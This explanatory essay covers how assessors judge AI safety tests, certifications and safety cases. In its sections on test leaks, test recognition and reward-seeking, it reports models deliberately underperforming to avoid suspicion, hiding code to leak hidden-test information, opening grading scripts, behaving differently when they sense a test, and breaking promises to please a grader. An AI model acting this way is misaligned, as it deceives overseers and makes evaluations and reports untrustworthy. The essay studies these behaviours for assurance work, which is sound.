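The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

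With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs. Some scenarios must have more than five runs, because a score such as GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is impossible with exactly five in each. The table compares ways of enlarging such a test, assuming *r* is 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 42 |
| 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 49 |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
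| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 417 |

Running the same 25 scenarios ten times as often would add little information. At this correlation, they can never provide more information than 50 independent runs, however many times the tester repeats them. Spreading the original 125 runs over 125 scenarios would triple the information they provide, although writing a good scenario takes far more work than rerunning one.

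Suppose an agent never cheats in those 125 runs. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure formula would put its cheating rate below 2.4%. If the agent behaves identically every time it meets a scenario, there are only 25 independent observations and the bound is 11%, the same as for the auditor's 25 clean records. A clean result can't show which case applies, because *r* can't be estimated when every run has the same outcome. The scheme has to take *r* from earlier tests of similar models or, more conservatively, count scenarios instead of runs.

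In the published results, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a scheme had a limit of 5%, this agent would pass under simple acceptance but not with a guard band. Its rate is clearly different from that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1% could well be noise. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, in which case even 25 is too high a count.

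More runs show how often an agent cheats in these particular scenarios, but a certificate is supposed to cover tasks that the assessor didn't test. Milletarì and Kundu warn that their formula treats the tasks as random draws from a larger population, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

AI graders have a similar problem. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), language models rated how appropriate language learners' messages were. Running one model with one prompt five times instead of once raised a reliability coefficient (maximum 1) only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings from two models with two prompts each reached 0.88. An assessor who grades each answer five times with the same model mostly gets a more precise measure of that model's tendencies.

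Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make runs agree, unless the low setting is the one under study. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, so the assessor would get a repeatable result for a configuration that customers may never use. It can also turn differences between runs into differences between questions, which repetition cannot average out. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest achievable variance triples.

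### Retesting until a pass

A company with a failure rate of 5% passes the 59-draw test only 4.8% of the time. But if it can retake the test whenever it fails, its chance of passing at least once is 22% within five attempts and 50% within 14, even if it improves nothing. If only the last report counts, nobody outside the company will know about the earlier failures.

A less obvious version occurs within a single assessment. Suppose the assessor finds one failure in 59 draws and, out of fairness, extends the sample to 93, where the plan allows one failure. If a second failure turns up, the assessor extends it to 124, and so on up to 181. A company with a 5% failure rate would pass any one of these plans at most 5% of the time. But it would pass the full sequence nearly 12% of the time, because it passes if it meets any one of the five limits. The extra draws are harmless only if the scheme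 has planned for them and calculated the limits for the whole sequence.

So the rule should state in advance when testing stops. ILAC and OIML both expect the decision rule to exist before the measurement. For AI tests, it should also cover these points:

- which runs are void, for example because the test server crashed, and who decides this without seeing the result;
- what has to change before a retest, such as a new version with a documented fix;
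- that the retest uses fresh draws as well as the cases that failed, since the developer may have fixed only those;
- that the report lists every attempt, including the ones the company abandoned.

The list of attempts probably matters most, because it lets readers take the 95% at face value if the pass was the first attempt and discount it if it was the ninth. However, a company can still rehearse privately on its own copy of the test. Rehearsals that lead to real improvements are welcome, but if the company merely picks the luckiest of 14 near-identical versions, the assessor should test that version on new cases.

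### Random or chosen items

The formulas work only for random draws from a complete list. Experienced assessors often prefer to choose items themselves, and this is often a better way to find failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 release records, ten of which are faulty, and all ten are among its 50 emergency releases. A random sample of 59 records has a 54% chance of missing all ten. An assessor who suspects the emergency releases and checks 25 of them is almost certain to find at least one faulty record.

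Even if those 25 records are clean, the assessor cannot use the zero-failure formula to report a failure rate below 11% for the whole company. The records support that figure for the emergency releases only if the assessor picked them at random from that group. The random sample therefore has to be large enough to support the verdict on its own. A failure in the chosen sample still counts, but it doesn't show how common failures are.

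For very rare harms, the skill of the search may matter more than the number of attempts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, in which an expert team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harmful response, if the benchmark has to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety, even if it has broken many models before.

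To rely on such a team, a scheme's operators would have to know both rates. They could estimate them by giving the team some models with planted weaknesses and some without, and counting how often the team succeeds against each kind. The planted weaknesses would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

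## When a test of an AI model counts as evidence

More test runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if the testers used the wrong version of the model or the grader miscounts. Before relying on a score, an assessor should be able to answer yes to six questions:

1. Is the tested system the one that customers use?
2. Does the test measure the property in the requirement?
3. Did the testers try hard enough to bring out the behaviour?
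4. Were the test items new to the model?
5. Is the grader accurate?
6. Can another party rerun the test?

When testers make too little effort or test items have leaked, a test of safe behaviour usually makes a model look safer than it is. So if the answer to question 3 or 4 is no, a failing score still counts, but assessors should treat a passing score as "inconclusive". If the answer to question 2 is no, neither score counts.

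### The right system and the right property

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, says that the tested system includes prompts, guardrails, data sources, memory, tools, permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. Testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled.

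The rule for the retailer's refund agent already requires the assessor to compare the test copy's settings with the live agent's. But some differences are deliberate. Testers may switch off the safety filters to see what the model could do if somebody got around them, and the score then describes the model without its filters.

A test can go out of date even if it perfectly matched the deployed system when it was run. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, from a new model version to wider permissions or a different group of customers. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided that the company can show that the rest is unaffected. Showing this seems feasible for a new refund limit, but it is much harder after the company replaces the model, which could change almost any of the agent's behaviour.

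Assessors can partly judge whether a test measures the right property by reading it carefully. Suppose a requirement forbids the agent to reveal one customer's data to another, and the test asks for a stranger's address 500 times and counts refusals. The agent could refuse every time and still copy that address into somebody else's delivery confirmation. A more reliable check is to run the test on a system known to break the requirement, such as a copy of the agent deliberately altered to leak customer data. If that copy passes, the test does not measure whether an agent meets the requirement.

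### Effort, leaks and reruns

To judge the testers' effort, an assessor needs a log showing who tried, for how long, with which tools, and how the number of successes grew. If the testers stopped after twenty hours of attacks, with two successes in the first ten hours and three more in the next ten, they stopped too early.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A low score on a test of dangerous abilities could have the same cause, so the assessor should read some of the failed attempts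 as well as count them.

Test items can leak into training data if they are on the public internet or if the developer has used them before. The developer can search its training data for them, but the assessor has to trust the result, and the search may miss paraphrases. Writing new items of similar difficulty and comparing the scores is safer. If a model refuses 99% of the old harmful requests but only 90% of the new ones, the old score is no longer much use as evidence.

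Leaks can also happen during the test. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues found that training versions of OpenAI's o3 model opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of runs on some tests. Assessors should check the logs for access to the grader's files before they accept a score.

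To rerun a model test, an assessor needs the test records that belong in the working file, the program that runs the items, and the same version of the grader. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, counts such reruns as "confirmatory" assessment, along with reviews of the developer's methods, and distinguishes both from applying independent methods. The distinction matters because a rerun, like any re-performance, can show that the developer reported its score honestly, but not that the test was good.

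### Correcting a score for grader error

A test with thousands of runs usually needs an automated grader, often another language model, to decide which runs failed. Two people can check how often the grader errs by labeling a sample of runs independently, without seeing its answers, and then resolving their disagreements. The sample must contain many real failures. A random sample from a model that rarely fails may contain almost none, so the testers may have to collect failures from weaker models or provoke them.

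The labels give two rates. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real failures that the grader flags. The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of clean runs that it flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader should flag a share

m = s·p + a·(1 − p)

of all runs. Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

p = (m − a) / (s − a).

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 runs, so *m* is 5%. In the labelled sample, it flagged 160 of 200 real failures and 8 of 400 clean runs, so *s* is 80% and *a* is 2%. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. The grader probably caught about 31 of 38 real failures and wrongly flagged about 19 clean runs.

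In this case, the uncorrected score made the model look worse than it was. With these error rates, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of about 9%. Above that rate, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the uncorrected score is too low. For example, if the same grader flagged 24% of a worse model's runs, the corrected rate would be 28%.

If the limit is 4%, the correction turns a fail into a pass, so an assessor should be wary of it. The estimate of *a* is based on only eight false alarms, and the real value could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 5.1% down to 1.3%, before counting any other uncertainty. It would be better to have people read all 50 flagged runs, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of the other 950 to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

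These error rates also apply only to one version of the grader and one kind of output. A new model may write more convincing excuses than its predecessor and fool a grader that used to be accurate, so the assessor needs fresh labels for each new model.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a factory's pressure gauge, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. This can happen if something in the prompt suggests a test, such as a fictional company with an implausibly convenient secret.

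Developers and evaluators have begun to measure how often models' reasoning refers to who is grading them. The following results come from Højmark and colleagues, who ran the o3 tests themselves and took the Claude results from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Finding |
|---|---|
| Early and late training versions of o3 | Wrote about the grader in 30–32% of runs, and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, in tests designed to reveal this |
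| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Different internal patterns for tasks that were easier or harder to cheat on, and a difference that grew during training |

The first figure comes from tests built to provoke such reasoning, and the others come from training, so none of them gives the share of safety tests that a model recognises. They do show that an assessor can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal everything. Any mention of a test in that reasoning is a warning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

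Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognized tests of this tendency. GPT-5.5 had to choose between the code style that users wanted and the one that the grader rewarded. It treated the choice as a test and used the style that users wanted. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

An assessor can estimate how much an agent's recognition of a test might affect its failure rate. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%, and its reasoning mentions a possible test in 600 of the 1,000. If all 20 failures are among the other 400 runs, the failure rate there is 5%. That figure is probably closer to what customers will see, but it could still be too low, because the agent may have recognized the test in some of those 400 runs without writing it down. The comparison works best within a single scenario, since the scenarios that look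 most like tests may also differ in how much they tempt the agent to misbehave.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by replaying real customer requests in a copy of the live environment instead of inventing a scenario. They can then mix test runs with ordinary ones and ask the model which are tests. If it does much better than guessing, a pass on those tests deserves less weight.

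### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called **reward-seeking**. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

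Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by varying what the model was taught about the grader. They had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles, training manuals and other documents about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader rewards in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's.

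In symbols, if *R* is the share of runs that show a style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, the other doesn't) − logit R(the other wants it, the grader doesn't),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). Using log-odds keeps the gap from shrinking when a style is already very common or very rare.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They also used two opposing authorities, because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

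To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did shift it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the method is better at showing changes in a model's leanings than at measuring their absolute level.

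The main experiment used four versions of o3 without safety training, saved at different points in one training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of code style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

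| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The method also picked out two models whose training by Redwood Research, another safety group, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of code style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

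The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and it does not cover the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. An assessor should also be wary of a small gap in a new model. It could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or just that the documents didn't work, since the researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results. Outsiders can use the method only if the developer lets them train copies of the model.

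### What a favourable result can still support

An assessor who tested only the late version that believed the grader rewards honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. That figure would be accurate for that test but would poorly predict what the model does when it believes that something else earns the reward.

A favourable result still shows that the model does not misbehave in these situations through incompetence or habit, which probably account for many ordinary failures. The result should also carry over to deployments that give a reward-seeking agent much the same reason to behave well as the test did, such as one where the retailer checks every refund and the agent has good reason to believe this. It is much weaker evidence about deployments where nobody checks or the checker is easy to fool.

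This problem has less effect on tests of controls outside the model. If the payment service holds every refund above $500, whatever the agent asks for, the agent's reasons for asking do not matter. When a requirement allows a choice, testing such controls is often better.

For behaviour that depends on the model itself, the verdict should state the test conditions. An assessor can defend "the agent broke no promises in 181 runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 70 of them", but not "the agent is honest". Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a failure may teach the model only what the grader rewards in that setting, so a retest after a fix should use situations that differ from the one that exposed the problem.

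### AIUC-1, a scheme that combines tests and documents

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is a working scheme that uses such tests. Its July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

Six of the requirements call for tests by an outside party. The testers attack the agent, try to get harmful or out-of-scope answers from it, test additional risks from the agent's own risk list, look for invented facts, and check whether it misuses its tools. Five of the six require a test at least every three months, and the guidance for the sixth, on attacks, recommends quarterly tests.

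According to AIUC, external auditors it has accredited assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. BSI is one of the firms that audit the controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, describes this work as a review of production code, configuration and logs. Because AIUC also sells the insurance, the arrangement has obvious conflicts of interest.

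AIUC illustrates the evidence with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool:

| Evidence | Type | Who examines or produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that define which tools the agent may use | Configuration | Auditor |
| Limits on the rate or value of transactions | Configuration | Auditor |
| Records of the agent's tool calls | Log | Auditor |
| Human approval of sensitive actions, if the company selects this control | Supplemental control | Auditor |
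| Attempts to make the agent exceed its authority | Technical test | AIUC |

This is close to the refund rule in the section on acceptance rules, but human approval is only a supplemental control here, so a retailer could apparently hold the certificate even if nobody approves its large refunds. The requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are looser still, because the company must "implement or document" guardrails. A company could read this as permission to supply a description instead of a working control.

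AIUC-1 does better on the first of the six questions because its tests cover the configured agent as well as the underlying model. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so each vendor can choose what the term means and which product to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

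An agent whose company changes its prompts every week can change many times between quarterly outside tests. During that time, the company has to decide which changes need formal approval and test those itself before release. The quarterly results are therefore the only regular outside check on whether those decisions were right.

The public requirements contain no pass thresholds. The only numbers in them are testing intervals. For example, they require quarterly tests for invented facts but don't state how many the agent may invent and still pass. They also don't mention the grader's error rate or whether the agent recognised the tests. AIUC may well apply limits in its own reviews, but outsiders can't use unpublished limits to check a verdict or compare two certificates. The omission seems inconsistent with AIUC's advice that case studies of AI in finance should give the acceptance criterion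 for each test.

KPMG's certificate for its aIQ Capture platform illustrates what buyers are told about test results. KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests and no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. If 900 independent runs had produced no failures at all, the failure rate would be below about 0.33% at 95% confidence. But KPMG reported only the absence of critical and major vulnerabilities, so any number of runs could have produced minor failures. The tests also covered several risks, so there were fewer runs for each.

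In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy calls it the first of its kind. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

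The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers a company's general controls but not risks specific to agents. Bramwell and the Journal of Accountancy both call the product an "assurance certification", which is less helpful because AIUC had told the Financial Stability Board in July not to treat certification and assurance as synonyms. A buyer should ask for the accountant's opinion and the AIUC-1 certificate separately and compare their scopes and dates, since a sound opinion on the company's controls provides little evidence about an agent the company added later.

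## How assessors judge a safety argument

Some requirements are too broad to check with a single test or threshold. If a standard requires a robot to be "acceptably safe around people", tests can cover some of the ways it might hurt someone, its design may rule out others, and workplace rules are supposed to prevent the rest. The auditee then has to explain why the tests, design and rules are enough together. It does so in a **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

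AI makes such arguments harder to avoid. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it, but a trained model has no separate part for each behaviour. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes safety cases as the basis for approving AI safety components in the EU. It notes that notified bodies do not yet have an accepted, systematic way to assess such components.

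### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot that carries pallets through warehouses at up to 1.5 metres per second and detects people with a camera and an AI model. A very small safety case for it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the robot is acceptably safe in a staffed warehouse. Two narrower claims support this one: the robot detects every person in its path, and it stops within 1.2 metres of detecting someone.
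- **Argument:** the robot can seriously injure people only by driving into them, so it is safe if it detects them and stops quickly.
- **Evidence:** the model detected the person in all 3,000 test encounters, and the robot stopped within 1.2 metres in every braking test.
- **Assumptions:** the lights are on, the floor is clean and dry, and nobody rides on the robot.

### Reviewing the robot's case

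The assessor first checks whether the claims cover the hazards. It helps to draw up a separate list from accident reports and conversations with warehouse staff before opening the manufacturer's, because gaps in a tidy list are hard to notice. Here the assessor would learn that pallets can slide off when a robot brakes hard. The argument treats collisions as the only serious danger, but better brakes would increase the danger from sliding pallets.

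Assessors next test each inference by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if the supporting claims are true. For example, if someone steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the robot can detect them at once, stop within 1.2 metres as claimed, and still hit them. The argument needs another claim, perhaps that the robot slows down near the ends of racks.

The assessor also looks for **defeaters**, facts that would make a claim false or break its connection to the evidence. For a robot with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

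d = v·t + v² / (2a).

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.2 metres, as claimed. If dust on the floor cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the distance becomes 2.7 metres. The manufacturer assumed a clean floor, so the assessor should inspect some actual floors to check that assumption.

The assessor then traces the evidence from the claim back to the raw records. The claim was that the model misses nobody, but by the zero-failure formula, 3,000 encounters without a miss show only that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of people, at 95% confidence. In a warehouse with 200 encounters a day, a 0.1% miss rate would mean one miss every five days. The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent, so the evidence is much weaker if the logs show the same 20 employees walking past in bright vests.

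Finally, the assessor records each remaining doubt, who accepted it and why, and what would reopen it. Some doubts can be monitored after release. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector whose safety case is no longer valid after, say, five missed detections in successive frames. Such a monitor needs a second source of information, because the detector cannot count the people it missed.

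Assumptions about safeguards need the same monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded its February verdict. The filters had been off for eleven months, which an assessor who had read only their description could not have known.

Locherer and colleagues want assessors to be able to examine claims, arguments and evidence in isolation, without testing the complete system. This would save a lot of time, but claims can share a weakness. The dust that lengthens the robot's braking distance may also settle on its camera, so two claims that each hold with a small margin could fail together. An assessor therefore still has to examine the whole case, and probably the whole robot.

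### UL 4600 and its prompts

The UL 4600 standard requires a safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL published the current third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, on 17 March 2023. This edition added self-driving trucks to the standard's scope (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

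The standard sets no maximum accident rate and no minimum number of test miles. Instead, it lists topics, called *prompt elements*, for the safety case to address, and the manufacturer decides how to argue each one. The prompts come in four grades:

| Grade | Can the safety case leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | No |
| Required | Only if the prompt does not fit the product, and the safety case explains why |
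| Highly recommended | Yes, with a recorded reason |
| Recommended | Yes |

If the pallet robot has no laser scanner, the manufacturer can omit a required prompt about scanner faults and explain why in one sentence. But the manufacturer can't omit brake faults on the grounds that the brakes have never failed, because that is a claim about how likely a failure is and belongs in the argument, with evidence.

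The manufacturer first assesses itself against the standard. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), renamed this step from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". An independent assessor then has to check that the safety case covers the prompts, that the reasons for any omissions are acceptable, and that the arguments and evidence support the claims. Two assessors should mostly agree on whether the case addresses a prompt, since this is close to what Common Criteria calls a "check". They will agree less often on whether the case addresses the prompt well. The assessor has to be independent of the development team but can work for the same company, so a buyer should ask who the assessor was.

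A product can also conform to UL 4600 and still be unsafe. In its scope statement, UL describes the requirements as necessary, "but possibly not sufficient", for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to the standard's lists of prompts. An assessor who treats those lists as complete will miss anything they leave out. Assessors do better to compare them with a list of their own.

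### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, researchers in dependable software, proposed a stricter way to build and review safety cases in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020). One of their worries is confirmation bias, because people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass and tend to collect evidence that it should.

Their method allows only five kinds of step in an argument. The author can make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculate one value from others, or connect a claim to evidence. Each step needs side claims that justify it. For example, if the manufacturer divided the claim that the robot is safe into claims about detection and braking, it would have to write down that there are no other serious hazards. A reviewer who knows about falling pallets would object at once, but could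 easily overlook the same assumption in twenty pages of prose.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims and side claims are true, the conclusion must be true. All the doubt is then in the claims themselves, where a reviewer can look for it. Their overall goal is *indefeasible* justification, which means that the argument's authors and reviewers have searched hard enough for defeaters to be confident that no new fact would change the decision. They also want authors to record the defeaters they have answered, so that reviewers don't have to rediscover them.

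For evidence, they separate what a test measured from what the result is supposed to show. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they suggest judging the connection with a confirmation measure. One such measure for evidence *E* and claim *C* is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)],

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a good detection model would pass the manufacturer's test 95% of the time. If a bad model would pass 60% of the time because the test is easy, the evidence scores only 0.23. If a bad model would pass just 5% of the time, it scores 0.90. Evidence that would look the same either way scores 0.

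Assessors usually guess these probabilities, but estimating how often a bad model would pass at least makes them think about the right question. The argument for the method as a whole is mostly theoretical. A convincing test would be to train one of two groups of assessors in Assurance 2.0, give both groups the same flawed safety case, and count the flaws each group finds.

### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

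Some researchers want to go further and calculate how confident an assessor should be in the final conclusion. The attraction is that small doubts add up in a way people easily underestimate. In a deductive argument, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises:

doubt in conclusion ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

If a safety argument has ten premises and there is a 1% doubt about each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. With twenty premises and a 5% doubt about each, that limit is 100%, so it provides no assurance. If those twenty doubts are independent, the chance that all the premises are true is only 36%, even though each one looked fairly solid to the assessor who reviewed it.

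*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, found that the techniques can produce implausible results. Proponents had usually offered an example in which the answer looked reasonable, with no experiment or historical study to show that the technique works. If a technique averaged confidence over ten claims, for instance, a manufacturer with 95% confidence in nine of them would get an overall confidence of 85.5% even if the tenth were known to be false.

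No technique can correct for a hazard that the argument leaves out, either. The falling pallet would not affect the robot's score, because no claim mentions it. Bloomfield and Rushby do use probabilities, but they first require the argument to be logically sound, which seems the right order. The probabilities then help assessors find the weakest premises, though a single figure on a certificate would look far more exact than it is.

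A safety argument that expresses its doubts in words instead of numbers still has to combine them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". Of the four lines of argument it gives, two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four, which can be legitimate because independent pieces of evidence reinforce each other. For example, suppose the initial odds of misalignment are 1 to 9 and each of two independent findings cuts them to a third. The probability falls from 10% to about 3.6% after the first finding and about 1.2% after the second. If the second finding merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 3.6%. So an assessor would need to know how much the four lines have in common. One relies on experience with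 earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones, and a model that can fool the assessment might weaken both.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct.

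BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. It had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was among them. BAE presented the task to the ministry as complete, without disclosing how much remained. The ministry's project team later rated the duct hazard as "tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

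QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role, did not properly read BAE's reports, and supported the sign-off anyway. Almost everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case merely documented a conclusion they had already reached.

It would have taken little expertise to see the problem. The doubts were on record, and anyone who counted the open hazards could have asked how the case could be finished. A scheme can adopt a simple rule that a safety case cannot pass while any potentially fatal hazard is open or unclassified. That rule would not have been enough by itself, because the project team misjudged the duct hazard and closed it, so someone would also have had to inspect the duct.

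Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents and wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would start from what could go wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some AI developers now submit arguments about catastrophic risk to outside reviewers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. A scheme needs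 some way to record this combination, because a pass would reward a poor argument and a fail would suggest that the model was dangerous.

Access has varied a lot between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

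For its November work, METR had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. This arrangement is closer to the second AI Assurance Level than the first, but with less testing.

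METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

The public evidence is a good deal looser than "about twice" suggests:

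| Analysis of benchmark scores | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Trend that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that the acceleration was small. METR's estimate depends partly on evidence that the reader can't see.

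On the same day, METR published its review of the August report's argument about automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

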